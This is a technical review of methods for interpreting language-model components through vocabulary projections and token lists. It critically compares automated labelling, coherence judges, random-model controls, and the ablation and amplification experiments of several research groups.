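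The first example may also explain part of a disagreement the researchers called "a major inconsistency". In their hand labels, the strongest direction of a matrix was usually uninterpretable because it listed very common tokens. The later directions became gradually less readable. GPT-3's labels showed neither pattern. The list of "prepositions" in its prompt consists of very common tokens, so the prompt led GPT-3 to label as interpretable the kind of list the researchers had rejected.

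As a control, the researchers projected directions from random matrices and saw no semantic structure in the resulting token lists. They did not report how often GPT-3 would have found a theme in those lists, and readers need that rate to interpret the main result. Suppose that GPT-3 accepts 95% of coherent lists and half of incoherent ones. If it accepts 75% of all lists, then 56% of all lists are coherent. If it instead accepts no incoherent lists, the same 75% acceptance rate means that 79% are coherent.

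A reader of the work also pointed out that when two directions have nearly equal strengths, a tiny change in the matrix can rotate them into each other, so the decomposition may return arbitrary mixtures. The researchers replied that the strengths in their attention heads were spaced widely enough to avoid this.

They also tested some labels by editing the model. Subtracting s_i · u_i · v_iᵀ from a matrix deletes one direction and leaves the others intact. On a prompt where "fire" was the expected next word, deleting the "fire" direction from the head in layer 22 lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting other directions did. Deleting the head's "ice" direction raised the log-probability of "fire". These results are better evidence for the two labels than rereading the lists would be. But they found it surprisingly hard to change the model's overall behaviour. Many layers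 have similar effects, so deleting a direction from one head or MLP was rarely enough.

### Descriptions that begin with activations

The best-known automated labels are based on activations rather than token lists. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and describe what the neuron responds to. A model then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations.

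OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2, of which just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Even a high score does not show how a neuron affects the model's output. OpenAI's summary of the work gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might cause the model to capitalise the next word or might help it count sentences. The neuron would get the same description and score in either case.

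Bills and colleagues also tried "next-token explanations", which describe a neuron by what comes next in the text. Liu and Deng say these generally failed to match the baseline. They think this is because single neurons mix several meanings, and they expect the idea to work better for SAE features. Scoring by activations would also put any description of outputs at a disadvantage. For example, "promotes words for ice" correctly describes the toy neuron that fires on "tax", but anyone who used it to predict the neuron's activations would get them wrong.

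Even high-scoring descriptions can also be inaccurate about when a neuron fires. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the highest-scoring descriptions written by GPT-4 and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 (1 is perfect for both). It also intervened on the neurons and found no evidence that they had a causal role in how the model processes the concepts in their descriptions.

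In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested whether descriptions of the text that activates a feature can predict which tokens the feature promotes. They trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and had Anthropic's Claude describe the SAE features from text that activated them. Claude then received a description and a token it had not yet seen, and predicted whether the feature should make that token more likely to come next. Half of the tokens came from the top of the feature's vocabulary projection and half were random.

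Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It would get the same scores by knowing the answer for 48% of the tokens with features and 16% with neurons, and guessing on the rest.

This test grades a description of when a component fires by using it to predict which tokens the component promotes. A low score could mean that the description is bad, that the token list is incoherent, or that the component responds to one concept and promotes another. A good score is more informative, because the description and the token list come from different data. The SAE is trained only on the MLP's activations, without the weights that turn them into logits. Bricken and colleagues therefore argue that if a feature's effect on the logits makes sense, this must be due to the model and cannot be an artefact of the text.

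There are two reasons not to expect 74% elsewhere. The model has only one layer, so no later layer can change what a feature adds to the logits, and the vocabulary projection is as accurate as it can be. The wrong answers were also easy to rule out because they were random tokens. A vague description such as "something to do with science" is enough to tell "theorem" from a random token, but not from a token that a neighbouring feature promotes. Drawing the wrong answers from the lists of similar features would test whether the descriptions are specific.

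Bricken and colleagues also had a person grade features on a 14-point scale. The grader interpreted each feature using both its top tokens and the text that activated it, then rated how well the tokens and the text each fit that interpretation. At most 3 of the 14 points depended on how well the tokens fit. Because the grader had already used the tokens to form the interpretation, the rating measures whether one interpretation fits both the tokens and the text, and does not test a prediction.

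### What newer pipelines do with the top tokens

Automated labelling has become routine since then, but it usually treats token lists as secondary evidence. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a four-step prompt for it. The labelling model picks out interesting tokens in the activating text, notes what the examples have in common, lists the tokens that the neuron boosts in next-token prediction, and then writes an explanation. Because the explanation also draws on the activating text, readers can't tell from the finished label how much the token list contributed.

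Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse features, has a page for one feature in GPT-2 Small whose top tokens include " Most", "Most", " Many", "most" and " Highest", with scores from 3.10 down to 1.65. The list of bottom tokens begins with "vein", "else" and "nonsense", with scores around −0.6. A reader can see that the positive list has a theme and much larger scores. A language model given both lists without the scores might look equally hard for a theme in each.

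Neuronpedia's automated labels can rely on a list of tokens that looks like a vocabulary projection but comes from the text. For one feature, the labelling model worked from the tokens that activated the feature most and the tokens that came right after them. Because "of" followed "Importance" and "All" followed "Everywhere", it described the feature as recognising the beginnings of titles and predicting how they continue. But the tokens that follow in a text show what the model being explained should predict at that point, whether or not this feature contributes to the prediction. Only the vocabulary projection or an intervention can link the feature itself to "of".

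Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the projection's top tokens to a language model and use its answer as a standalone description. Grading still mostly concerns the inputs that activate a component. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several language-model agents to split a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings, defines the best explanation as the one that most faithfully predicts the neuron's activation on held-out data. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) adds a score for whether intervening on a feature has interpretable effects, and reports that this explains some features that the older scores miss.

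### A judge that agrees with a formula

Liu and Deng used a language model to check their coherence scores. They showed Llama-3-70B-Instruct a feature's top five tokens and asked whether the tokens together expressed one coherent meaning, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The prompt contained six worked examples and did not reveal the feature's scores. For each of three models, and for both the input and the output side, they sampled eight layers. From each layer they took 1,000 features that passed all three coherence tests and 1,000 that failed all three.

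They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the output side of Gemma-2-2B, the judge and the formula agreed on 91.2% of features. Half of the sample had passed, so chance agreement was 50% and kappa was 0.82. Across all six combinations, kappa averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.80 to 0.87, which is excellent agreement by the usual conventions.

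The sample overstates the agreement between the judge and the formula because it leaves out features that pass some tests and fail others, which are very common and the hardest to judge. Liu and Deng's three scores have rank correlations of roughly 0.6 with one another. If the scores are normally distributed, about 28% of features are above all three medians, 28% are below all three, and 44% are in between. The formula classifies all the features in between as non-semantic. If the judge answered "yes" for half of them, then with Gemma-2-2B's results for the other two groups, agreement over all features would be 73% and kappa only 0.46.

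The judge and the formula also score the same tokens, so both will give a high score to a list such as "cold", "Cold", "colder". Their agreement supports using the formula instead of the judge on clear cases, since the formula takes less compute, but it cannot show that either measures what a component does.

In Gemma-2-9B, the judge rated 14% of the output lists that had failed all three tests as coherent. Some of these lists may have broad themes, such as animals, which the spelling score penalises. For others, the judge may have reported a theme that wasn't there, as GPT-3 did. We would need to know how often the judge rates lists from random vectors as coherent to separate the two explanations, but the check included no such lists.

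### Would meaningless components pass?

Researchers have run such controls for descriptions based on activations, with uncomfortable results. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with randomized weights. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so its features should not correspond to any learned computation.

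Llama-3.1-70B wrote descriptions of 100 features drawn from each SAE, based on text that activated them. It then read passages in which special characters marked certain tokens, and judged from the description whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise.

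The control suggests why random models do so well. In a random transformer, the token "span" still starts with the same vector every time it appears, and the later layers don't erase this pattern. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on "span", and a language model can describe it as "the word span". That description is correct and will predict the feature's activations almost perfectly, but it doesn't reflect anything the transformer learned.

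Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens activate a feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. So the SAEs found different kinds of features in trained and random models, but the average score did not reflect this.

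Earlier results had been more favourable. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, they found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with their own experiments, where random models scored relatively low at 70 million parameters and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Another group found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be a special case, because many of its concepts are single words that appear only rarely, and SAEs are designed to find that kind of structure. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork need not be rare.

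Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds each feature's output vector. They fixed the encoder at random values in one version and the decoder in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, training could change the output vectors, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

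GPT-4o-mini described 200 features of each kind from up to 15 activating passages, then had to distinguish 50 other activating passages from 50 that did not activate the feature. For one popular SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 0.90 with normal training and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder. The random encoder did clearly worse, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. These scores come from a single training run. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

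Neither study scored token lists, so neither result applies directly to them. The tests in this section compare as follows.

| Test | What the label comes from | What the grade depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture's GPT-3 sweep | Token list | A second look at the same list |
| Bills and colleagues | Activating text | Predicting activations |
| Bricken and colleagues | Activating text | Picking out top tokens of the projection |
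| Liu and Deng | No label; the judge reads five tokens | Agreement with coherence scores |
| Heap and colleagues | Activating text | Recognising which tokens activate the feature |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Activating text | Recognising which passages activate the feature |

Token lists would probably be better than activation-based descriptions at revealing that a transformer is random. In one version that Heap and colleagues built, the unembedding matrix is random too, so the tokens' output vectors are unrelated to their meanings. The feature for "span" would still fire on "span", but its token list would be random tokens from the vocabulary. A careful labeller should answer "no pattern", and accuracy on Bricken and colleagues' test should fall to about 50%.

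In a randomised SAE with a completely frozen decoder, every output vector is random, so a token list describes noise even if the feature fires on a clear concept. The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than you might expect from a cosine of 0.8 with the random starting direction. An output vector of length 1 can be 0.8 · r + 0.6 · u, where r is that starting direction and u is a learned direction perpendicular to it.

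Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions. If the token vectors also have length 1 and point evenly in all directions, the random part typically changes a token's score by 0.8/√2304, or about 0.017. The largest increase among the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would be only about 0.08. A token with a cosine of 0.5 with u gets 0.30 from the learned part. Tokens that match the learned part could therefore fill the whole top of the list, and a readable list from such a feature would not be a false positive.

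Labels for token lists need the same control as coherence scores. Lists from random vectors in a trained model should go through the same labeller and judge as the real lists. Because token vectors cluster, a label based on the first five tokens of a random list could sometimes predict the next five, so the baseline would be somewhat above chance.

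## Does removing a component lower the tokens on its list?

Ablation tests a token list directly. If the list is accurate, removing the component from the running model should make the listed tokens less likely. Coherence scores and automated labels don't depend on whether this happens.

### The test step by step

1. Choose a text on which the component is active and run the model on it. Record the component's activation z and the logits of the tokens on its list.
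2. Subtract the component's contribution, z · v, from the residual stream at the component's own layer, where v is its output vector.
3. Run the later layers again on the altered stream. (Skipping this step gives the direct effect instead of the total effect.)
4. Subtract each listed token's old logit from its new one. A negative number means that removing the component lowered the token, as the list predicts.
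5. Do the same with a matched control, which is a component of similar size and activity whose list does not contain these tokens.

The fifth step is necessary because removing almost anything from the stream changes every logit a little.

An SAE reproduces the model's activations imperfectly. If we remove a feature by replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, we also remove everything the SAE failed to capture. Cho and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the feature's contribution from the original stream.

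Several other choices affect the result. The table works them out for the toy component, counting only the direct effect.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Where the component is most active (activation 3): "ice" −6.0 | Where it is barely active (activation 0.2): "ice" −0.4 |
| Replacement value | Zero: "ice" −6.0 | The component's average activation, say 2: "ice" −2.0 |
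| Sign | Signed change: "tax" +2.4 | Absolute change: "tax" 2.4 |
| Reference point | The token's own logit: "ice" −6.0 | Relative to the average change of all four tokens: "ice" −4.05 |

Testing on the texts where the component is most active measures the largest effect it can have, and testing on random texts measures its usual effect. Both are legitimate, but a large effect on the texts where the component is most active is weak evidence of a large effect on random texts.

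Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average activation. Zero suits an SAE feature, which is off on most text. A neuron may never be near zero in normal use, and setting it to zero can then put the model in a state that never otherwise occurs. Mean ablation avoids this but misses constant effects, so a neuron that adds 6 to the logit of "the" on every text would appear to do nothing.

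An absolute change doesn't show whether a component promotes or suppresses a token. Measuring a single token is also a weak test of a list, since the other nine tokens in a list of ten might not change. A stricter test would compare the predicted and measured changes for the whole list. It would also subtract the average change over the vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

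### Coherent features against incoherent ones

Liu and Deng ran an ablation test on 100 SAE features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B, all of which had passed their three coherence tests. For each feature, they took the passage that activates it most on Neuronpedia and cut it off at the token where the activation peaks. They then set the feature to zero and recorded the absolute change in the next-token logit of the first token on the feature's list.

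The control for each feature came from the same layer and had failed all three coherence tests. It had to be active at the same position in the same passage, and the length of its output vector had to be within 5% of the feature's. Depending on the layer, 51 to 99 of the 100 features had such a control. The table shows some of the 16 layers.

| Model | Layer | Pairs | Median change, coherent feature removed | Median change, control removed | Pairs in which the coherent feature had the larger effect |
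|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 | 89 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 93 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40 | 83 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 92 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 62 | 3.74 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 51 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, removing a coherent feature changed the logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, while removing a control changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. The coherent feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs. A drop of 0.8 more than halves a token's odds relative to a token whose logit stays the same, and a drop of 7.1 divides them by about 1,200.

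Liu and Deng conclude that the vocabulary projection carries a causal signal. This is well supported for coherent features when they are most active. The experiment can't show whether incoherent features affect their own tokens, because it scored both features in each pair on the coherent feature's top token.

| | Coherent feature's top token | Incoherent feature's top token |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the coherent feature | 0.8 to 7.1 | Not measured |
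| Remove the incoherent feature | 0.02 to 0.13 | Not measured |

There was no reason to expect the incoherent feature to affect a token from another feature's list. It might affect its own top token, however, because an incoherent list like "ice, Tuesday" can predict effects as large as a coherent one like "ice, cold". Filling in the right-hand column would show whether coherence is related to the size of the effect.

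Liu and Deng also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output distributions before and after the removal. This measure doesn't depend on the choice of token, and is zero if nothing changed. Its median was 0.02 to 0.38 for coherent features and 0.0001 to 0.005 for the controls. So removing a control did very little to the model's predictions as a whole, but it could still have had a large effect on the control's own top token if that token was already improbable. For example, a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 could lose 5 logits, and the KL divergence would stay below 0.0001.

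The controls may also have been less active on the test passages than the features they were paired with. Ablation removes the activation times the output vector, and Liu and Deng matched only the vector's length. According to Cho and colleagues, every output vector in the Gemma SAEs has a length of 1, so on Gemma the matching excluded nothing. Each test used the passage on which the coherent feature is most active, while the control only had to be active there at all. If the coherent feature's activation was 60 and the control's was 3, ablating the coherent feature removed 20 times as much. The median effects differ by a factor of 11 to about 230, so unequal activations could explain much of the gap in some layers but probably not in all of them.

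The changes are absolute values, so a feature whose removal raised its top token would also count in favour of the list. This is unlikely to be common in the last layers, where little computation remains to reverse the direct effect. It could plausibly happen in layer 5 of a 42-layer model, and the published medians can't rule it out.

### Features that stand for one token

Cho and colleagues fix two of these problems by using ordinary text and signed changes. Their experiment covers only single-token features, the rare SAE features that fire on one word and its variants. These are a good place to start because it is clear which token should be affected.

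Cho and colleagues chose which features to ablate using only the features' output vectors. They computed the cosine between each output vector and every row of the model's embedding matrix, and called the best match the target token. A feature qualified if its best cosine was above 0.2 and if the gap between its best and second-best cosines, divided by the best, was in the top 1% for its layer. The Gemma models have tied embeddings, so for them this procedure is close to projecting each feature onto the vocabulary and keeping the features for which one token stands out.

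They then ran the models on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens from web pages. At every position where a feature was active, they removed it and recorded the change in the target token's logit. As controls, they used other features of the same SAE whose typical activation, when active, was within a factor of two of the tested feature's.

The experiment covered all 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. The SAEs came from GemmaScope and LlamaScope, which are public collections for the Gemma and Llama model families, and from a community project, the BatchTopK SAEs. In 178 of the 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the target token significantly more than removing controls did, after a correction for the number of tests.

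| Model and SAEs | Significant layers | Median change, single-token features | Median change, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0.00000 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | −0.00038 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | −0.00043 |
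| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.00120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0.00000 |

Removing a feature usually lowers its target token, as expected. In Llama, this happened for 88.3% of 2,872 single-token features. But outside Llama the typical effect is tiny. A change of −0.0024 lowers a token's probability from 10% to 9.98%, while the Llama median of −0.37 would lower it to about 7.1%.

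### Significant but small

A significant result in this experiment means that single-token features tend to rank below the controls, but the p-value doesn't measure how far below. In layer 8 of Gemma-2-9B, 141 features lowered their tokens by 0.006 on average, with a p-value of 0.0003. In layer 30 of Llama, 13 features lowered theirs by 0.108, 18 times as much, with a similar p-value of 0.0002.

The controls had almost exactly zero effect, which made significance easier to reach. Their effects may have been so small because many of them weren't active. Cho and colleagues matched the controls on how strongly they fire when active, but measured them at positions where the single-token feature was active. A typical SAE feature is off at most positions, and removing a feature that is already off changes nothing. Liu and Deng required their controls to be active at the right position but didn't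 match activation strength. A good control should be active at the measured position and matched on activation strength.

The effect depends heavily on the kind of word. Cho and colleagues counted how often removing a feature changed the target logit by more than 0.1 (a change of 0.1 shifts the odds by about 10%).

| Kind of token | Mean change in logit | Features that move it by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
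| Numbers and digits | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | −0.033 | 9% |

Content nouns make up 52% of the single-token features, and numbers less than 1%. So the features people like to show as examples, whose lists are about one concrete thing, mostly have little effect on that thing's token in ordinary text.

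The experiment also measures the effect at an odd position. A feature for "Manhattan" fires mainly where "Manhattan" has just appeared, and the logit recorded there is the model's score for "Manhattan" as the next token. People rarely write the same noun twice in a row, so "Manhattan" was already an unlikely next token, and even a large drop in its logit would hardly change what the model writes.

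Liu and Deng found changes of about 1 to 7 logits in Gemma-2-9B, while Cho and colleagues found a median of 0.0055 in the same model. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the larger figures come from the one passage where each feature is most active, and the smaller one averages over every position where the feature is even weakly active. The two groups also selected different features. The smaller figure is the better guide to what a feature does on a typical page.

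### Opposite trends in the same model

In the Gemma-2 models, removing a feature lowers its token more when the feature is in a later layer. With the GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the mean change grows from −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to −0.262 in the last. Cho and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the layers after each removal and found that early removals disturbed these intermediate readings 4 to 16 times as much as late ones. Early features mostly affect the output through other components, while late features write almost directly to the logits, the situation a vocabulary projection describes.

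Llama shows the reverse, as the mean change shrinks from −1.83 in layer 1 to −0.99 in layer 16 and −0.11 in layer 30. Yet Liu and Deng found that the effect of coherent features in Llama rises from 1.21 in layer 16 to 4.64 in layer 30.

The likely cause is that the two studies chose features with different matrices. Llama's embeddings are untied, so a token's embedding and unembedding vectors differ. Liu and Deng projected the output vectors through the unembedding matrix, which finds features that point towards a token's unembedding vector. Cho and colleagues compared them with the embedding matrix, and so found features that point towards a token's embedding vector. In an early layer, a feature of this second kind helps record which token the model has just read. Later layers need that record to raise the token's logit.

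This also suggests a different reading of a result that Cho and colleagues treat as one of their main findings. After removing each feature, they applied the logit lens at the same layer and checked whether the target token's rank stayed within twice its old value. They call this "recovery", although they measure it before any later layer can respond to the removal. The rank stayed within the limit for 96 to 98% of features under LlamaScope. Under GemmaScope, it did so for 62 to 71% of features in the two Gemma-2 models and 91% in Gemma-3-1B. Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are "locally redundant", meaning that other features in the same layer compensate for the missing one.

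But the logit lens uses the unembedding matrix, and these Llama features were chosen for their resemblance to input vectors. In an untied model, input and unembedding vectors can be almost unrelated, as Lopardo and colleagues found in OLMo. Removing the feature would then hardly change the token's rank at that layer, even if no other component compensated. Redundancy is also hard to reconcile with the final logits, which fell far more in Llama than in any other model. If this reading is right, these features have a strong total effect on a particular token but almost no direct effect, and their token lists would not reveal the total effect.

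### Is the effect just alignment?

The selection method may also guarantee the result. Cho and colleagues chose features whose output vectors point towards the target token, and in a tied model the arithmetic means that such a vector raises that token's logit. They therefore looked for controls that were not single-token features but had the same cosine to the target token.

Such controls are rare. With GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, the median single-token feature had at most two close matches among 16,384 features, and in the four Llama layers examined the median was zero. The median change was +0.00004 for the 315 close matches found in five Gemma layers, against −0.0032 for the single-token features. Another comparison used the five nearest controls for each feature, even if the match was poor.

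| Model and layer | Mean change, single-token features | Mean change, nearest controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | −0.475 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 |

The single-token features had a significantly larger effect than the controls in eight of the nine layers tested, all except layer 6 of Gemma. But in layer 1 of Llama, the controls had 69% as much effect, even though they were much less aligned with the token.

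An evaluation of token lists tests whether a feature's alignment with a token's output vector predicts its effect on that token, so it would be strange to treat alignment as a nuisance variable. If vocabulary projection works, two features with the same alignment and the same activation should have the same direct effect on the token. On Gemma, the closely matched controls had almost no effect, and among 2,950 control removals the cosine did not predict the damage (a rank correlation of −0.024). These results would be evidence against token lists if the controls were active, but uninformative if the controls were mostly off. Recording each control's activation along with its effect would resolve this.

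The effect also depends on the SAE. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. An ablation result for one SAE's feature therefore can't be carried over to another SAE's feature with a similar list.

### Testing knowledge instead of logits

Another test is to remove a component and check whether the model still has knowledge of the concept on its list. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, a study of "unlearning", which means removing information, such as private or harmful information, from a trained model. They needed to know where the model stored the information to check whether it was really gone.

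Hong and colleagues used vocabulary projections to find neurons whose token lists clearly express one concrete concept, and built a benchmark of hundreds of such concepts in two models. Ablating these neurons removed the models' knowledge of the associated concepts and made the models less vulnerable to attacks that try to recover erased information.

This is good evidence that a readable list can help identify a neuron that matters. Answering questions about a concept takes many tokens that may not be on the list, so the result tests a broader claim than the logit experiments do and doesn't show that the listed tokens themselves were affected.

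The benchmark is also less suited to measuring how often lists are right. If the researchers keep only the neurons that pass the damage test, every neuron in the final set will have a clear list and a matching effect, whether 90% of the clear lists passed or 10% did. It would be useful to know the pass rates for neurons with clear lists and for neurons with unclear lists.

They also found that existing unlearning methods hardly changed the concept neurons and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. The projection uses only a neuron's output vector, so a suppressed neuron's list looks the same as before. The list can therefore still be accurate about what the neuron would add to the logits, even though the model has stopped using it.

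### When other components do the same job

Many researchers distrust small ablation effects because a model may have several components that do the same thing. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, give this reason for amplifying and reversing features instead of ablating them. They study SAE features that affect whether a chatbot speaks as its usual assistant self or as a character. An SAE may split one concept over several features, so removing one leaves the others in place. The model may also hold the same information at several positions in the text and recover it from one when it is missing at another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had tied it to.

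The argument from redundancy is sound for behaviour but much weaker for logits. Suppose three components each add 2 to the logit of "ice", and the next-best token, "snow", is 3 behind. Removing one of the three leaves "ice" ahead by 1, so the model still writes "ice" and each component seems useless. But the logit of "ice" falls by 2 each time, as the token lists predict. Redundancy within a layer can hide a component's total effect if later layers make up for the loss, but it can't hide the direct effect, because the logits are sums (apart from normalisation).

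Splitting a concept across more features can make each feature's effect smaller. Cho and colleagues compared SAEs that allow a fixed number of features to be active at once, all trained on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. Removing a single-token feature lowered its token by 0.152 on average with 25 active features, but by only 0.036 with 100, as one would expect if more features contribute to the same effect. However, SAEs of another design showed no such trend, with changes of about −0.04 whether 14 or 95 features were active on average.

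Removing the features together is a better response to suspected redundancy. If ten features all promote "ice", removing all ten should lower "ice" by roughly the sum of their predicted contributions. If it doesn't, redundancy was not the explanation. Without this test, any failed prediction could be blamed on redundancy, since one can always suppose that some other component compensated.

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, ran a similar test for a different property, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They removed 300 SAE features one at a time, which changed calibration error by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. Steering the model with groups of the 50 to 300 features that had seemed most useful didn't help either, and with the top 128, accuracy fell by 0.12 percentage points. Yet a small network trained on the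 model's activations improved both accuracy and calibration, so the activations did contain the relevant information. It may be spread over far more features than they combined, or SAE features may be the wrong units for it. Redundancy among a few hundred good features seems unlikely to explain the results, although they steered with the groups and did not ablate them.

Amplification avoids the problem of redundancy but is prone to false positives. When Danilov and colleagues ran their steering test on random directions, 72%, 60% and 40% passed in the three layers they studied. Most of these directions had no clear common effect, and none reproduced the assistant-like behaviour the researchers were mainly interested in. Even so, because so many random directions pass, a positive amplification result can't by itself overrule a negative result from ablation.

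Ablating a component can have no effect because the component was inactive, so this should be checked before attributing the result to redundancy. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model whose true features were known. In a well-trained SAE, 22 features matched a true feature almost perfectly in direction, but 2 of them never fired when that true feature was present. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 never did. Ablating these features had exactly zero effect because there was no activation to remove.

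Some of these cases arose because the toy model had stored two features as opposite directions on one line. An SAE feature on that line activates for only one of them, but steering the model in the SAE feature's reverse direction still produces the other. Bal then tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small. Seven had a closely matching SAE feature, and one of those seven features had no causal effect.

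## Does amplifying a component raise the tokens on its list?

Unlike ablation, amplification can test a component on text where it would normally be inactive. The experimenter runs the model on the same prompt with and without raising the component's activation. If the token list is accurate, the logits of the listed tokens should rise.

The result depends heavily on how far the experimenter raises the activation. A small increase may have no visible effect, and a very large one makes the model repeat a single word.

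### Choosing a strength

Clamping sets the activation to a fixed value. Adding raises it by a fixed amount. Scaling multiplies it by a constant, so an inactive component stays at zero.

The same increase can be mild for one component and extreme for another, because components differ in their usual activation, in the length of their output vectors and in how later layers react to them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a team led by EleutherAI therefore held the effect on the output equal across features, and let the activation vary. They measured the effect by the KL divergence, averaged over prompts:

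σ = average of Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the normal probability of token i, and q_i is its probability under amplification. For each feature, they searched for an amplification strength that brought the divergence within 10% of a target.

If a feature raises the logit of only one token, and that token normally has a probability of 1%, a divergence of 0.25 means its probability rises to about 26%. At a divergence of 0.5 it rises to 43%, and at 1 to 65%.

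Gur-Arieh and colleagues used divergence targets of 0.25 and 0.5. They also tried 0.5 and 1 on 800 features from Gemma-2-2B and got similar results, but the model's text got worse. At a divergence of 1, a feature for buying things made the model write "purchase" over and over.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested the token lists of individual SAE features. They took the top 20 tokens of each feature's vocabulary projection and computed two scores.

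The input score tests whether the list describes when the feature fires. For each feature, they collected 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate it and noted the token with the highest activation in each. If T is the set of these tokens and L is the token list, the score is the share of T that is on the list:

S_in = |T ∩ L| / |T|

The output score tests whether the feature promotes the listed tokens. They gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times that of the most active feature on the prompt. They then found the listed token that ranked highest in the model's prediction and computed

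P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

S_out = P(amplified) − P(normal)

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

Suppose the highest-ranked token on a list normally ranks 5,000th of Gemma-2's 256,000 tokens, with a probability of 0.00001. Then P(normal) is (1 − 5,000/256,000) × 0.00001, or 0.0000098. If a listed token ranks first after amplification, with a probability of 0.8, P(amplified) is 0.799997, and the output score is 0.8 to four decimal places.

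The rank hardly matters in this formula. A token with a probability of 0.01 can't rank lower than 100th, so the factor in brackets is at least 0.9996. In practice, the output score is the amplified probability of the most likely listed token, minus its normal probability, which is usually tiny. A list can therefore score 0.8 because one token became much more likely, even if the probabilities of the other 19 didn't change. To save time, Arad and colleagues suggest skipping the normal run, since listed tokens are rarely likely after a neutral prompt. Skipping it would inflate the score of a list that includes a common word such as "the".

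They drew 100 random features from each layer of two models, 2,600 from Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 from Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Cho and colleagues found that ablation in these models also had larger effects in later layers.

Few features scored high on both. Early token lists in Gemma are therefore often good records of what activates a feature but poor predictors of what it promotes.

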